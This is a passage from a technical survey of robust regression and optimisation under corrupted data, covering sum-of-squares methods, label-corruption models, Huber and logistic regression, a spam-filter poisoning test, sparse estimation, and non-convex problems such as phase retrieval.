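When the features have only four bounded moments and an unknown covariance, robust gradient descent and Sever have error of order √ε, even if the noise is independent. Bakshi and Prasad's bound under the same conditions is of order ε^(3/4). The gradient methods are less accurate because they use only an upper bound on the variance of the gradients. If the clean gradients have variance 1, a 1% share of corrupted gradients can lie about 10 away in the same direction undetected, which shifts the mean by 0.1.

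A check on the fourth moment would be stricter. At θ*, a clean gradient is the noise times the features, so if the two are independent and each has a bounded fourth moment, the gradient does too. An ε share of corrupted gradients at distance D adds εD⁴ to the fourth moment, so they can go undetected only if D is at most of order ε^(−1/4). At 1% corruption, that distance is about 3.2, and the corrupted gradients shift the mean gradient by εD, or about 0.032.

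An eigenvector calculation finds the direction of largest variance, but no comparable method is known for the direction of largest fourth moment, and finding that direction is NP-hard in general.

### The sum-of-squares algorithm

Bakshi and Prasad avoid a direct search over directions. Like the later algorithm of Anderson and colleagues for Gaussian features, theirs looks for a repaired dataset that agrees with the observed one on a 1 − ε share of the rows, and a parameter θ at which the average gradient over that dataset is zero. Its moment conditions are different:

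- The repaired features and the residuals both have bounded moments up to order k.
- The products of residuals and features also have bounded moments. The algorithm drops this condition if the noise may depend on the features.

The algorithm searches for the solution with the smallest squared loss. With enough rows, the original clean dataset and its least-squares fit satisfy these conditions, so a solution exists. By the Hölder argument, any other solution with a similarly small loss must have a parameter close to θ*.

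Klivans, Kothari and Meka used a similar search in 2018, but required only that the two datasets agree on enough rows. They used the moment bounds only in their analysis. Their prediction error was of order ε^(1/2−1/k). For k = 4 and ε = 1%, that is 0.32, ten times the newer bound for independent noise.

The algorithm solves a sum-of-squares relaxation of this search, which replaces the unknown solution with a list of numbers treated as averages over many solutions, one for each product of up to about k unknowns. These numbers must give every squared polynomial of low degree a non-negative average, but they need not come from a real probability distribution. A semidefinite program can find such a list, and the algorithm returns the entries for θ.

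This works because any inequality that can be proved from the conditions by adding and multiplying squares of low-degree polynomials also holds for these artificial averages. Much of the paper's technical work consists of rewriting the Hölder argument as a proof of this kind.

The algorithm also needs the moment bounds to have short sum-of-squares proofs, not just to be true. For instance, suppose the coordinates of x are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The fourth moment along a vector v is 3(v₁² + … + v_d²)² − 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴). This is at most three times the squared variance along v because the difference, 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴), is a sum of squares. Gaussians and all strongly log-concave distributions also have proofs of this kind.

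The algorithm also needs a lot of data and computation, about (d log d)^(O(k)) rows and n^(O(k)) time. If the hidden constants in both exponents were 1, d = 100 and k = 4 would require 10⁸ rows, ignoring the logarithm, and 10³² operations. The result therefore shows that polynomial time is enough in principle, but the algorithm isn't practical. The user must supply ε and the moment bound, but not σ, Σ or κ.

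For Gaussian features, setting k to about log(1/ε) gives an error of order σε log(1/ε). The running time is then n^(O(log(1/ε))), which is no longer polynomial if ε shrinks as the data grow. The Gaussian filter achieves the same error faster, but it requires independent noise, which this algorithm does not.

### Labels corrupted without sight of the data

Extreme features matter less if the adversary can change only labels and must choose the changes without seeing the features or noise. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, study the model y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ + w + b, where the corruption b is nonzero with probability ε and independent of both the features x and the noise w. A faulty sensor might produce such errors, but an attacker who can read the features before changing a label can make b depend on x.

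Their algorithm reads one row at a time and moves θ a small step along x if the label is above the prediction, or along −x if it is below. It returns the average of all the values θ takes. This is stochastic gradient descent on the absolute error |y − ⟨x, θ⟩|. The size of a residual doesn't affect the step, so an enormous label does no more harm than a moderately wrong one.

For Gaussian features with mean zero and Gaussian noise, the expected gradient of this loss is a positive multiple of Σ(θ − θ*), the population gradient for squared loss. Corruption reduces the multiple but doesn't change the gradient's direction. The squared prediction error is therefore of order σ²d/((1 − ε)²n), once n is large enough for the effect of the starting point to fade. For any fixed ε below 1, the error goes to zero as n grows. With d = 100, a million rows and half the labels corrupted, the prediction error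 is about 0.02σ, ignoring constants.

The method needs neither σ nor ε. Corruptions that are small compared with the noise raise the bound less, because an effective share can replace ε in it. If every corruption has size σ, this share is 39% of ε.

Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, remove the Gaussian assumptions. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to a cap R and linear beyond it. Their method doesn't need ε, but needs bounds on ‖θ*‖ and on the noise to set R high enough that no clean row's residual exceeds it. Earlier work by D'Orsi and colleagues required the noise and corruption together to be symmetric around zero. Norman and colleagues avoid this requirement by subtracting the mean from the features.

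The noise doesn't have to be symmetric if it is independent of the features and the features have mean zero. At θ*, a row's gradient is its capped residual times its features, so the expected gradient is the product of their means, which is zero even if the residuals are skewed.

Without centring, the method can fail. Suppose the only feature equals 1 in every row, so its coefficient is an intercept. In an example by Norman and colleagues, the true coefficient is either 1 or −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of half the labels. Both cases produce the same data, with half the labels equal to 1 and half equal to −1, so no method can distinguish them.

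### Labels corrupted in response to the features

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, from April 2026, gives the adversary more information. Each label is still corrupted with probability ε, but the adversary sees the features of the row before choosing the new label. For standard Gaussian features, the best possible error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε/√(log(nε²/d + e))).

Pesme and Flammarion described blind corruption as the only model in which the error can vanish as the data grow. This result shows that the error can vanish here too, though extremely slowly. For d = 100 and ε = 10%, the second term is 0.046σ with a million rows and 0.023σ with a trillion.

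The improvement comes from rows with extreme features. In a problem with one feature, a label that is wrong by σ changes the slope implied by its row by σ/|x|. Using only rows with |x| above a cut-off t therefore reduces the effect of corruption from σε to about σε/t. A higher cut-off leaves fewer rows, so the best t grows only like the square root of a logarithm of n. If the features are clean, heavier tails put more rows above the cut-off, and the error falls faster. Heavy tails cause trouble when the adversary can target the extreme rows.

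In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian feature vectors have length close to √d, so selecting the long ones achieves little. The optimal estimator instead uses a modified regression depth that, for each direction, counts only the rows whose features are large along that direction. This estimator is infeasible to compute when d is large.

Fast algorithms probably cannot benefit from this effect. A linear program can compute median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors and has error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). The 2026 paper proves that to achieve an error g times smaller than σε, a statistical query algorithm needs at least d^(cg²) rows, where c is a constant, or exponentially many queries. A tenfold improvement would make the exponent 100c. The paper proves a similar bound for low-degree polynomial tests.

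If the adversary can also choose which labels to corrupt, the best error is again of order σε, even with unlimited computing time. The chance of corruption may then vary with the features, as long as it averages ε, so the adversary can concentrate the corruption on the extreme rows.

| What the adversary may corrupt | Best error with unlimited data | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, without seeing the data | 0 | 0 |
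| Labels, with the same probability ε in every row, after seeing the features | 0 | σε |
| Labels, concentrated in rows of the adversary's choice | σε | σε, up to logarithmic factors |
| Whole rows, under Huber contamination | σε | σε |

The table is for standard Gaussian features and small ε, and leaves out constants.

### Filtering the features, then Huber regression

Median regression fails if the adversary can also change features. With one feature and a line through the origin, median regression returns the weighted median of the slopes y/x, with weights |x|. In the earlier example, 95 clean rows with x = ±1 have a total weight of 95. Five corrupted rows with x = 20 and y = −40 have a total weight of 100, so the fitted slope is −2 instead of 2. Huber regression has the same weakness, because its cap limits the residuals but not the features.

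Pensia, Jog and Loh propose filtering the feature vectors once, without looking at the labels, and then running Huber regression on the remaining rows. Unlike robust gradient descent, their method does not need a new robust mean estimate at every step. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* lists it among the polynomial-time algorithms with nearly optimal error when the features are standard Gaussian and whole rows are corrupted.

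The method assumes that the features have identity covariance, or a known covariance so that the analyst can whiten them. In Huber regression, each row's gradient is its residual, capped at R, times its features. The covariance matters because, if the corrupted rows that survive the filter contribute λ to the features' variance in some direction, their effect on the average gradient in that direction is at most R√(ελ), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A suitable R is of order σ, so the analyst needs a rough idea of the noise level.

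When the covariance is known and the features have four bounded moments, the filter can reduce λ to order √ε. The error is then of order σε^(3/4), the same as the sum-of-squares rate for k = 4 and independent noise. For Gaussian features, λ falls to order ε log(1/ε) and the error to order σε√(log(1/ε)). If the analyst has only an upper bound on the covariance, λ may stay constant in some directions, and the effect on the gradient is again of order σ√ε. Pensia, Jog and Loh thus avoid the heavy computation of sum-of-squares by assuming knowledge of the covariance, which Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm does not need.

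### When ε and σ are unknown

An algorithm's guarantee no longer applies if the user's value of ε is too low, and the guaranteed error is larger than necessary if the value is too high. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to choose the value from the data.

Suppose an algorithm that assumes a corrupted share β has error at most f(β) whenever β is at least the true share, and f increases with β. The procedure has three steps:

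1. Run the algorithm for a series of values of β, each smaller than the last by a fixed factor such as 1.1.
2. Call two estimates compatible if the distance between them is at most the sum of their two error bounds.
3. Return the estimate for the smallest β that is compatible with the estimates for all larger values.

Let β₀ be the smallest value in the series that is at least the true share. The estimates for β₀ and all larger values are within their error bounds of the truth, so they are all compatible. The procedure therefore chooses β₀ or a smaller value. The error bound is not guaranteed for a smaller value, but its estimate must be compatible with the one for β₀, so the two estimates are at most 2f(β₀) apart. The estimate for β₀ is within f(β₀) of the truth, so the chosen estimate's error is at most 3f(β₀).

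Not knowing ε thus makes the error bound about 3 times as large. Covering values of ε from 50% down to 0.1% takes about 65 runs. Unlike the tournament of Prasad and colleagues, this procedure doesn't need a probability model of the data.

Jain and colleagues leave regression to future work. One obstacle is that the procedure requires a known f, and in regression f usually depends on σ and often on κ. They solved a similar problem for random graphs, where f depends on an unknown connection probability, by first running the algorithm with the largest allowed β to roughly estimate that probability. According to the 2026 paper on corrupted labels, a standard method of the same type can set its cut-off t when ε is unknown.

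If neither ε nor the variance has a known bound, the problem may have no solution. In an example from Jain and colleagues, nine tenths of the values in a sample are 0 and the rest are 21. The sample could be clean, with ε = 0 and a true mean of 2.1, or it could come from a distribution that always gives 0, with σ = 0 and a tenth of the values corrupted. An error bound proportional to σ√ε would be zero in both cases, so an estimator would have to return both 2.1 and 0 for the same sample. A tight upper bound on either ε or the variance is enough to restore the usual guarantee for a mean.

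The same ambiguity can arise in regression if the noise may depend on the features. Suppose x is 1 or −1, and y is 0 in nine tenths of the rows and 21x in the rest. The slope could be 0, with a tenth of the rows corrupted, or 2.1, with no corruption and very uneven noise. If the noise had to be independent of x, only the first explanation would be possible.

A wrong value of ε may do little harm in practice. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tests mean estimators on data with 20% corruption while varying the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most perform almost identically across this range. One filter removes fewer points per pass when the assumed share is low, but makes more passes until the data meet its stopping threshold. The exception is PGD, which gets worse when the assumed share is too low.

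These are tests of mean estimation, and regression can be less forgiving, as the tests of Sever by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest.

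## Logistic regression, support vector machines and sparse models

Many targets of poisoning, such as spam filters, are classifiers. They predict one of two labels, written here as y = 1 and y = −1. Two standard linear classifiers replace the squared loss with another convex function of the margin y⟨x, θ⟩, which is positive when the prediction has the correct sign:

- **Logistic regression** uses log(1 + exp(−y⟨x, θ⟩)). It models the probability that y = 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−⟨x, θ⟩)).
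- **Support vector machines** use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨x, θ⟩), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

Each row still contributes one gradient vector, and the population gradient is still the mean of the clean ones, so robust gradient descent and Sever apply unchanged. Their proofs assume that the clean gradients have bounded variance and that the loss has enough curvature for a small gradient to imply a nearly optimal θ. The first assumption is easier to satisfy in classification than in linear regression, but the second is harder.

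### Bounded gradients and vanishing curvature

For the logistic and hinge losses, a row's gradient is −y times its feature vector times a number between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, this number is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. For the hinge loss, it is 1 if the margin is below 1 and 0 otherwise. With squared loss, the factor is the prediction error, which has no upper limit.

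The variance of the clean gradients along any direction is therefore at most M, the largest eigenvalue of Σ, for every θ, so the bound does not grow with the distance to θ*. It also does not depend on fourth moments or the noise level. A wrong label can do only limited harm in a row with ordinary features, but a corrupted row can still have a very large feature vector and therefore a very large gradient.

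The weak point of logistic regression is the curvature of its loss. Rows that the model classifies confidently add little curvature, so most of it comes from rows near the decision boundary. For standard Gaussian features, the curvature at θ = 0 is 1/4 in every direction. When θ has a large length r, the curvature is about 0.4/r perpendicular to θ but only about 1.3/r³ along θ. At r = 10, the curvature along θ is about 0.0013, roughly 190 times smaller than at θ = 0.

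Prasad and colleagues therefore restrict θ to a bounded set. Recovering θ* itself requires some restriction. If θ* has length 10, about 5.5% of the clean rows have the less likely of their two labels. An adversary who controls 6% of the rows can flip all of these labels, so that the features determine every label exactly. Clean data from a far longer parameter in the same direction would look the same, so no method can tell the two cases apart, and the error in estimating θ* can be arbitrarily large.

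The ambiguity affects the loss much less. If the labels are an exact function of the features, the parameter of length 10 has an average logistic loss of about 0.07, compared with 0.69 for always predicting a probability of one half. Guarantees for classifiers therefore differ in what they measure as well as in their rates.

### Recovering the logistic parameter

Prasad and colleagues treat logistic regression as a generalised linear model, in which the loss has the form Φ(⟨x, θ⟩) − y⟨x, θ⟩ with Φ convex. Φ(t) = t²/2 gives linear regression, and Φ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) gives logistic regression with labels 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss on a row (x, y) is (Φ′(⟨x, θ⟩) − y)x.

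The general theorem assumes that the features have bounded eighth moments and that Φ′(⟨x, θ⟩) does not vary too much as θ moves away from θ*. The share of corrupted data that the method tolerates depends on how fast the variance of the gradients grows with the distance between θ and θ*. In linear regression, this growth limits the share to about 1/(κ² log d), as derived earlier. In logistic regression, Φ′ stays between 0 and 1, so the growth term disappears, α in the oracle condition is zero, and the method tolerates a constant share.

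Under Huber contamination and with enough data, the final parameter error is of order √(Mε log d), divided by the smallest curvature in the permitted set. This curvature can determine whether the bound is useful. With constants and M set to 1 and √(log d) omitted, 1% corruption gives a bound of about 0.7 when the set is a ball of radius 1, where the curvature is at least 0.14. For a ball of radius 10, the bound is about 76, which guarantees nothing because no two points in that ball are more than 20 apart.

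Poisson regression, which models count data, has the opposite difficulty. It is also a generalised linear model, with Φ(t) = eᵗ, but for Gaussian features its curvature grows without limit as the norm of θ grows. The parameter set must be bounded here too, because the step size depends on the largest curvature.

In a synthetic test, Prasad and colleagues gave clean Gaussian rows the label sign⟨x, θ*⟩. To make outliers, they flipped the labels of one class and greatly enlarged its features. As the dimension grew, ordinary logistic regression came to misclassify nearly every clean test row, and a support vector machine did no better than chance. The error of robust gradient descent grew only in proportion to ε. As in their regression test, the outliers' large features made them detectable. The test also falls outside the theorem, because no finite θ minimises the logistic loss when the labels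 are an exact function of the features.

### Bounding the loss instead

The classification theorems that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for Sever allow any relationship between features and labels, so the logistic model need not be true. They assume that the variance of the features is at most 1 in every direction and that few feature vectors lie near any hyperplane (at most a fraction of order δ within a certain small distance δ). Under strong contamination, Sever finds a θ whose expected hinge loss exceeds that of any other parameter by at most order ε^(1/4). For logistic loss, the bound has an extra factor of √(log(1/ε)).

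The exponent 1/4 is a compromise between two costs. Sever has to search within a ball of some radius R, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Inside the ball, the excess loss is of order R√ε, as in Sever's earlier bound for convex losses.
2. The best parameter may lie outside the ball. Shrinking it to length R does not increase the hinge loss of rows whose margin is still above 1 or below −1. Correctly classified rows keep a loss of zero, and misclassified rows become less wrong.
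3. Each remaining row loses at most 2. These rows lie within 1/R of the decision boundary, so by assumption their share is of order 1/R.

The total is of order R√ε + 1/R, which is smallest when R is about ε^(−1/4). Both terms then equal ε^(1/4).

This explains why the rates differ. If the analyst knows that the best θ has length at most 1, the second source of error disappears and the hyperplane condition is unnecessary. The excess loss is then of order √ε. If the loss also has constant curvature, as Prasad and colleagues assume, a parameter error of order √ε implies an excess loss of order ε, because a smooth loss is flat around its minimum. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.32 without either assumption, 0.1 with the length limit and 0.01 with both.

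The weakest bound guarantees little at ordinary levels of corruption. θ = 0 gives a hinge loss of 1, so an excess loss of 0.32 is a large part of the range from 0 to 1. For logistic loss at 1% corruption, the bound is about 0.68, while θ = 0 already achieves a loss of 0.69.

The theorem needs about d/ε rows, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with d⁵/ε² for Sever's linear regression theorem. Because the factor in the gradient is at most 1, a single bound on the clean features controls the variance of the gradients at every θ. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the good rows' average loss is accurate at every θ and their average gradient is accurate at the best θ in the ball, which is enough for a convex loss. They could not show that the average gradient is accurate at every θ.

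### Adding a penalty, and smoothing the hinge

Adding a penalty of ½μ‖θ‖² gives the objective curvature of at least μ in every direction, even when some features hardly vary. Jambulapati and colleagues use this to extend their accelerated gradient method to any convex loss, such as logistic loss, whose first and second derivatives as functions of ⟨x, θ⟩ are at most 1. The method requires only that the clean features have bounded second moments, and it allows strong contamination.

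The relevant condition number is that of the penalised loss, which is 1/μ for μ below 1 if the features' second moment is at most 1 in every direction. With about d/ε rows, the algorithm gets within order √ε/μ of the parameter that minimises the penalised population loss, provided ε is below a constant times μ². Its running time is about nd/√μ. At 1% corruption, with constants set to 1, the penalty μ must be at least 0.1, and the error bound at that value is 1. The penalised logistic solution then has length at most 3.7, so the bound is still somewhat informative.

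A larger penalty makes the penalised solution easier to estimate but moves it further from the unpenalised θ*.

The hinge loss has a corner at margin 1, where its slope jumps, and acceleration needs a smooth function. Jambulapati and colleagues therefore minimise the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the population loss F:

F_λ(θ) = the minimum over θ′ of F(θ′) + ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2λ).

With one feature and x = y = 1, F(θ) is max(0, 1 − θ). For λ = 0.2, the envelope is zero above θ = 1, a parabola between 0.8 and 1, and a straight line 0.1 below F when θ is less than 0.8. A smaller λ brings the envelope closer to the hinge but makes it bend more sharply near θ = 1.

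The algorithm cannot compute the envelope because F is unknown, but it needs only the envelope's gradient, which is (θ − θ′)/λ, where θ′ is the minimiser. It finds an approximate θ′ by an inner descent with robust gradients. This adds a factor of 1/ε to the running time.

The condition number is now 1/(λμ), so ε must be below a constant times (λμ)². With constants set to 1 and 1% corruption, μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2 just satisfy this condition. The error bound is then 0.45, for a solution of length at most 2.

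| Result | Main conditions | What the bound covers | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, logistic | True logistic model, bounded eighth moments, bounded parameter set | Distance to θ* | √(ε log d), divided by the curvature |
| Sever, hinge | Few rows near any hyperplane | Excess loss | ε^(1/4) |
| Sever, logistic | Few rows near any hyperplane | Excess loss | ε^(1/4)·√(log(1/ε)) |
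| Jambulapati and colleagues, smooth loss | Penalty μ, ε below about μ² | Distance to the penalised solution | √ε/μ |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, hinge | Penalty μ, smoothing λ, ε below about (λμ)² | Distance to the smoothed, penalised solution | √(ε/λ)/μ |

The table assumes features of unit scale and omits constants.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a support vector machine that separates spam from legitimate email. The data came from the Enron corpus and had 4,137 training emails, 1,035 test emails and 5,116 features. They generated poisoned emails using 96 settings of an algorithm published in 2018, which its designers had used to bypass several common outlier detectors.

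Each defence fitted the model twice, deleting the highest-scoring emails after each fit. Sever and the other filters scored the two classes separately. The number of deletions was large enough to allow for the possibility that the attacker put all the poison in the smaller class.

The test error without poison was 3%. With 1% of the emails poisoned, Sever's worst test error over all the attacks was 7.34%, while the baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Each baseline failed against at least one attack, though no single attack defeated them all.

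At 3% corruption, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error did not exceed 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks examined, but it was much higher on the other six. In those six, the first fit classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, with a margin of at least 1. These emails therefore had exactly zero hinge loss and zero gradient, so Sever could not identify them as outliers. Once Sever deleted the more conspicuous poisoned emails, the fit moved and misclassified the hidden ones, which then damaged the model but also had large gradients.

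A third round caught them and reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. The researchers deleted fewer emails per round to compensate, so the gain came from refitting more often, not from deleting more email. A poisoned row with zero gradient does no harm at the current fit but may do harm at the next, so an algorithm with a fixed number of rounds can stop too soon. The researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and a user without clean test data would not have known that two rounds were too few.

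A synthetic test with 500 Gaussian features gave similar results. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05% across 56 attack settings at each level of corruption up to 3%, compared with 5.8% on clean data. Deleting the rows with the highest loss instead gave an error above 30% at 1.5% corruption.

The spam dataset, like the regression datasets, is far too small for the theorem, which requires about d/ε rows, or half a million at 1% corruption.

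### More features than rows

Fitting a linear model with more features than rows is possible if most coefficients are zero. If at most k of the d coefficients in θ* are nonzero, a number of rows proportional to k log d is enough on clean data. Robust gradient descent loses this advantage because estimating a vector of d coordinates with small Euclidean error takes at least about d rows.

Liu, Li and Caramanis (2019), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, avoid estimating the whole gradient accurately. Their method, robust hard thresholding, repeats three operations:

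1. Estimate each coordinate of the gradient separately, by a trimmed mean that discards the largest and smallest values in that coordinate.
2. Take a gradient step.
3. Keep the largest coefficients of the new θ and set all others to zero.

The method keeps 4κ²k coefficients, which is 360 for k = 10 and κ = 3. The proof uses a fresh batch of rows at every step.

Because both θ and θ* have few nonzero coefficients, an error in the gradient matters only through its effect on a few coordinates at a time. The Robust Descent Condition expresses this. If G is the population gradient at θ and g its estimate, the condition requires

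|⟨g − G, θ′ − θ*⟩| ≤ (α‖θ − θ*‖ + ψ)·‖θ′ − θ*‖

for all sparse θ and θ′. It resembles the oracle condition of Prasad and colleagues, with ψ in place of β, but it tests the error only along sparse directions. If α is at most 1/32 of the smallest curvature m, the method converges to within order ψ/m of θ*.

For example, suppose d = 10,000 and every coordinate of the estimate is wrong by 0.01. The error vector has length 1, but its component along any direction with 20 nonzero coordinates is at most 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045. Coordinate-wise estimates were unsuitable in the first section because their errors add up to ε√d, but they are useful here because only about k coordinates matter.

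For sub-Gaussian data under strong contamination, Liu and colleagues obtain a parameter error of order

κ²σ(ε√k·log(nd) + √(k log d/n)).

Sparse logistic regression has the same bound without σ when the parameter is confined to a ball. For linear regression, the method needs about κ⁴k log d rows and tolerates a corrupted share of up to about 1/(κ²√k·log(nd)). With k = 10, n = 1,000, d = 10,000, κ = 1 and constants set to 1, that share is about 2%. It falls only to 1.5% if d rises to a million, but to about 0.2% if κ rises to 3 instead.

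Liu and colleagues call the error rate optimal, but it is optimal only while corruption is rare enough for the second term to dominate. In the example, this requires ε below about 0.6%, and above that level adding more rows hardly reduces the error.

Earlier methods tolerated corruption in a constant share of the data by using more elaborate estimators for sparse means. They needed about k² log d rows for a fixed ε and required Σ to be the identity or sparse. In 2019, Liu and colleagues described handling a constant corrupted share with an arbitrary Σ as an open problem.

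The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. With correlated features and 10% of the rows corrupted, the method converged steadily, and without noise it recovered θ* to machine precision. Another experiment used 1,257 daily closing prices of 452 stocks, regressing each stock on all the others and linking those with nonzero coefficients. Technology stocks clustered more clearly than with ordinary sparse regression. This result is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true links between stocks.

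Hard thresholding works when the coefficients themselves are sparse. In other problems, the parameter is built from a few members of a fixed set of "atoms", such as the paths through a network. For these problems, Zhuo, Liu and Caramanis (2020) propose an algorithm in *Robust Structured Statistical Estimation via Conditional Gradient Type Methods*. At each step, it takes the inner product of every row's gradient with each atom, computes a robust one-dimensional mean for each atom, and moves towards the atom with the smallest mean, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient vector. If the number of atoms is polynomial in d, the number of rows needed grows with log d instead of d.

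### Sparse regression with heavy-tailed features

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs*, apply hard thresholding to uncorrupted data with tails so heavy that the fourth moments of the features and the variance of the noise may both be infinite. The expected squared loss may then be infinite, so they define θ* as the sparse parameter at which the expected gradient is zero.

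Their method splits the descent according to what makes the gradient unreliable. Far from θ*, the cause is mainly the term ⟨x, θ − θ*⟩x, which multiplies features together and so magnifies extreme values. Near θ*, this term shrinks and the product of the noise and the features dominates. The tails of the features therefore determine how much data the algorithm needs to get close to θ*, and the tails of the noise determine its final error.

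The first stage reuses one half of the data for about log n steps, since it only has to bring θ close to the right value. The second stage splits the other half into fresh batches, one for each of about log k further steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants, that is roughly two batches instead of the seven needed for log n steps, so each of the final gradients is estimated from more rows. Both stages estimate each coordinate of the gradient by a median of block averages.

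The method also covers sparse logistic regression, where the features need only finite second moments. The logistic gradient is the feature vector times a bounded factor, so it avoids the product of features that makes linear regression require stronger moment assumptions.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim protection against arbitrary contamination. The block medians in their second stage have the weakness described earlier for the median of means. With about log d blocks per batch, which is about nine for d = 10,000, five extreme rows can control the result.

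## Non-convex models, neural networks and dependent data

When the loss is not convex, Sever's general theorem still limits the population gradient to order s√ε, where s² is the bound on the variance of the clean gradients. But this only makes the resulting θ an approximate stationary point. It may be close to the best solution, or it may be a poor local minimum, a point in a flat region, or a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

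### When a zero gradient means nothing

Phase retrieval, a problem from optics and X-ray crystallography, is a simple example. The labels follow y = ⟨x, θ*⟩² + w, and squaring removes the sign of ⟨x, θ*⟩. Since θ* and −θ* produce the same labels, finding either one counts as success.

With the loss ¼(⟨x, θ⟩² − y)², each row's gradient is (⟨x, θ⟩² − y)⟨x, θ⟩x. At θ = 0 this gradient is zero for every row, clean or corrupted, so a filter detects no excess variance and gradient descent never moves, even though θ = 0 predicts zero for every label.

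For standard Gaussian features, the population gradient is also zero at every θ that is perpendicular to θ* and has length ‖θ*‖/√3. These are saddle points. Ignoring the constant added by the noise, the expected loss is 0.67‖θ*‖⁴ at these points, 0.75‖θ*‖⁴ at θ = 0, and zero at θ*.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and even guaranteeing a stationary point requires a single bound s that holds for every permitted setting of the weights.

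A small network shows how large s can become. It has ten layers with one unit each and no nonlinearity, so its prediction is x times the product of ten weights. Suppose x is standard Gaussian and y = x. If all the weights are 1, every clean gradient is zero. If they are all 2, the prediction is 1,024x, and the derivative of the squared loss with respect to any one weight is 1,023x · 512x, which is about 524,000x². The standard deviation of this derivative is about 740,000, so s must be at least that large if the permitted set includes this point. At 1% corruption, the guarantee then allows a population gradient of order 74,000.

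Restricting the weights to a smaller set reduces s, but the set must still contain a good solution. The bound is also hard to check, because the analyst has only the corrupted data and the variance measured at one setting of the weights does not limit the variance at another.

The number of rows is another obstacle. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, about d/ε rows are enough for Sever's conditions to hold, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of corrupted rows. For a network with a million weights and 1% corruption, that is 100 million rows.

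A network with more weights than training rows can often fit every label exactly, including the poisoned ones. All prediction errors are then zero, and so are all the gradients of the squared loss, so Sever would find no outliers and stop. The theorem does not cover this case because one of its conditions fails: the average gradient over the clean training rows is zero, but the population gradient need not be small. Filtering during training, before the network has fitted the poisoned rows, avoids this problem but still needs a bound on the variance.

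The experiments by Diakonikolas and colleagues provide no direct evidence about networks, because ridge regression and support vector machines both have convex losses.

### Using curvature to leave saddle points

At a saddle point, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue, and moving along its eigenvector lowers the loss. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing*, use the Hessian to strengthen the guarantee. They robustly estimate the mean of the row gradients and, treating each row's Hessian as a long vector, the mean of the row Hessians. An optimisation method that tolerates errors in both estimates then finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the population gradient is small and no eigenvalue of the population Hessian is far below zero. The tolerance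 for the gradient is of order √ε times the spread of the row gradients, and the tolerance for the eigenvalues is of order √ε times the spread of the row Hessians.

In general, such a point can still be a poor local minimum. But in some problems, including phase retrieval and matrix sensing, every exact second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

Robust gradients alone do not seem to be enough. Yin and colleagues earlier added random perturbations to robust gradient descent, but their method's tolerance for negative eigenvalues is of order (εD)^(1/5), where D is the number of parameters. For D = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 1.6, which is too large to be useful in many problems.

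Matrix sensing recovers an unknown d × d matrix M* from weighted sums of its entries. The features in each row are a d × d matrix A of independent standard Gaussian weights, and the label y is the weighted sum plus Gaussian noise. The adversary may replace both the features and the label. M* has low rank k, which here means M* = U*U*ᵀ for some d × k matrix U*. The algorithm searches for U by minimising ½(⟨UUᵀ, A⟩ − y)².

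The algorithm works in two stages. The first stage can start at any U whose squared norm is at most Γ, and it ends close to a global minimum. The user must know that Γ is at least 36 times the largest singular value of M*. The second stage is ordinary robust gradient descent. Without label noise, the variance of the clean gradients is at most 8‖U‖² times the squared error of UUᵀ, so the gradient estimates improve as the error shrinks and the algorithm can recover M* to any desired accuracy.

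Let K be Γ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of M*. If the noise has standard deviation σ of at most kΓ, the final error in Frobenius norm is of order Kσ√ε. For larger σ, a single robust mean gives an error of order σ√ε.

The method needs about d²k²/ε rows and tolerates a corrupted fraction of at most order 1/(K³k³). If the unspecified constant is 1, this limit is at most about 0.002% even for k = 1, because K is at least 36 by definition.

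For matrix sensing, a simpler approach gives a better guarantee. If we ignore the low rank, the problem is linear regression with d² uncorrelated Gaussian features. The robust gradient descent of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reaches an error of order σ√ε from about d²/ε rows and tolerates corruption in a constant fraction of them. The result of Li and colleagues is therefore more useful as a demonstration of a general method than as a way to solve matrix sensing.

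An algorithm with unlimited computing time would need only about dk/ε rows, but Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, efficient statistical query algorithms need close to d² rows even when k = 1.

### Phase retrieval from a good starting point

Starting close enough to the solution also avoids saddle points. Buna and Rebeschini (2024), in *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval*, assume standard Gaussian features and independent noise with finite variance, and allow strong contamination. Within distance ‖θ*‖/9 of θ* or −θ*, the expected loss is strongly convex, and robust gradient descent works as it does for linear regression. Each step brings θ closer to the solution, so θ stays within that distance.

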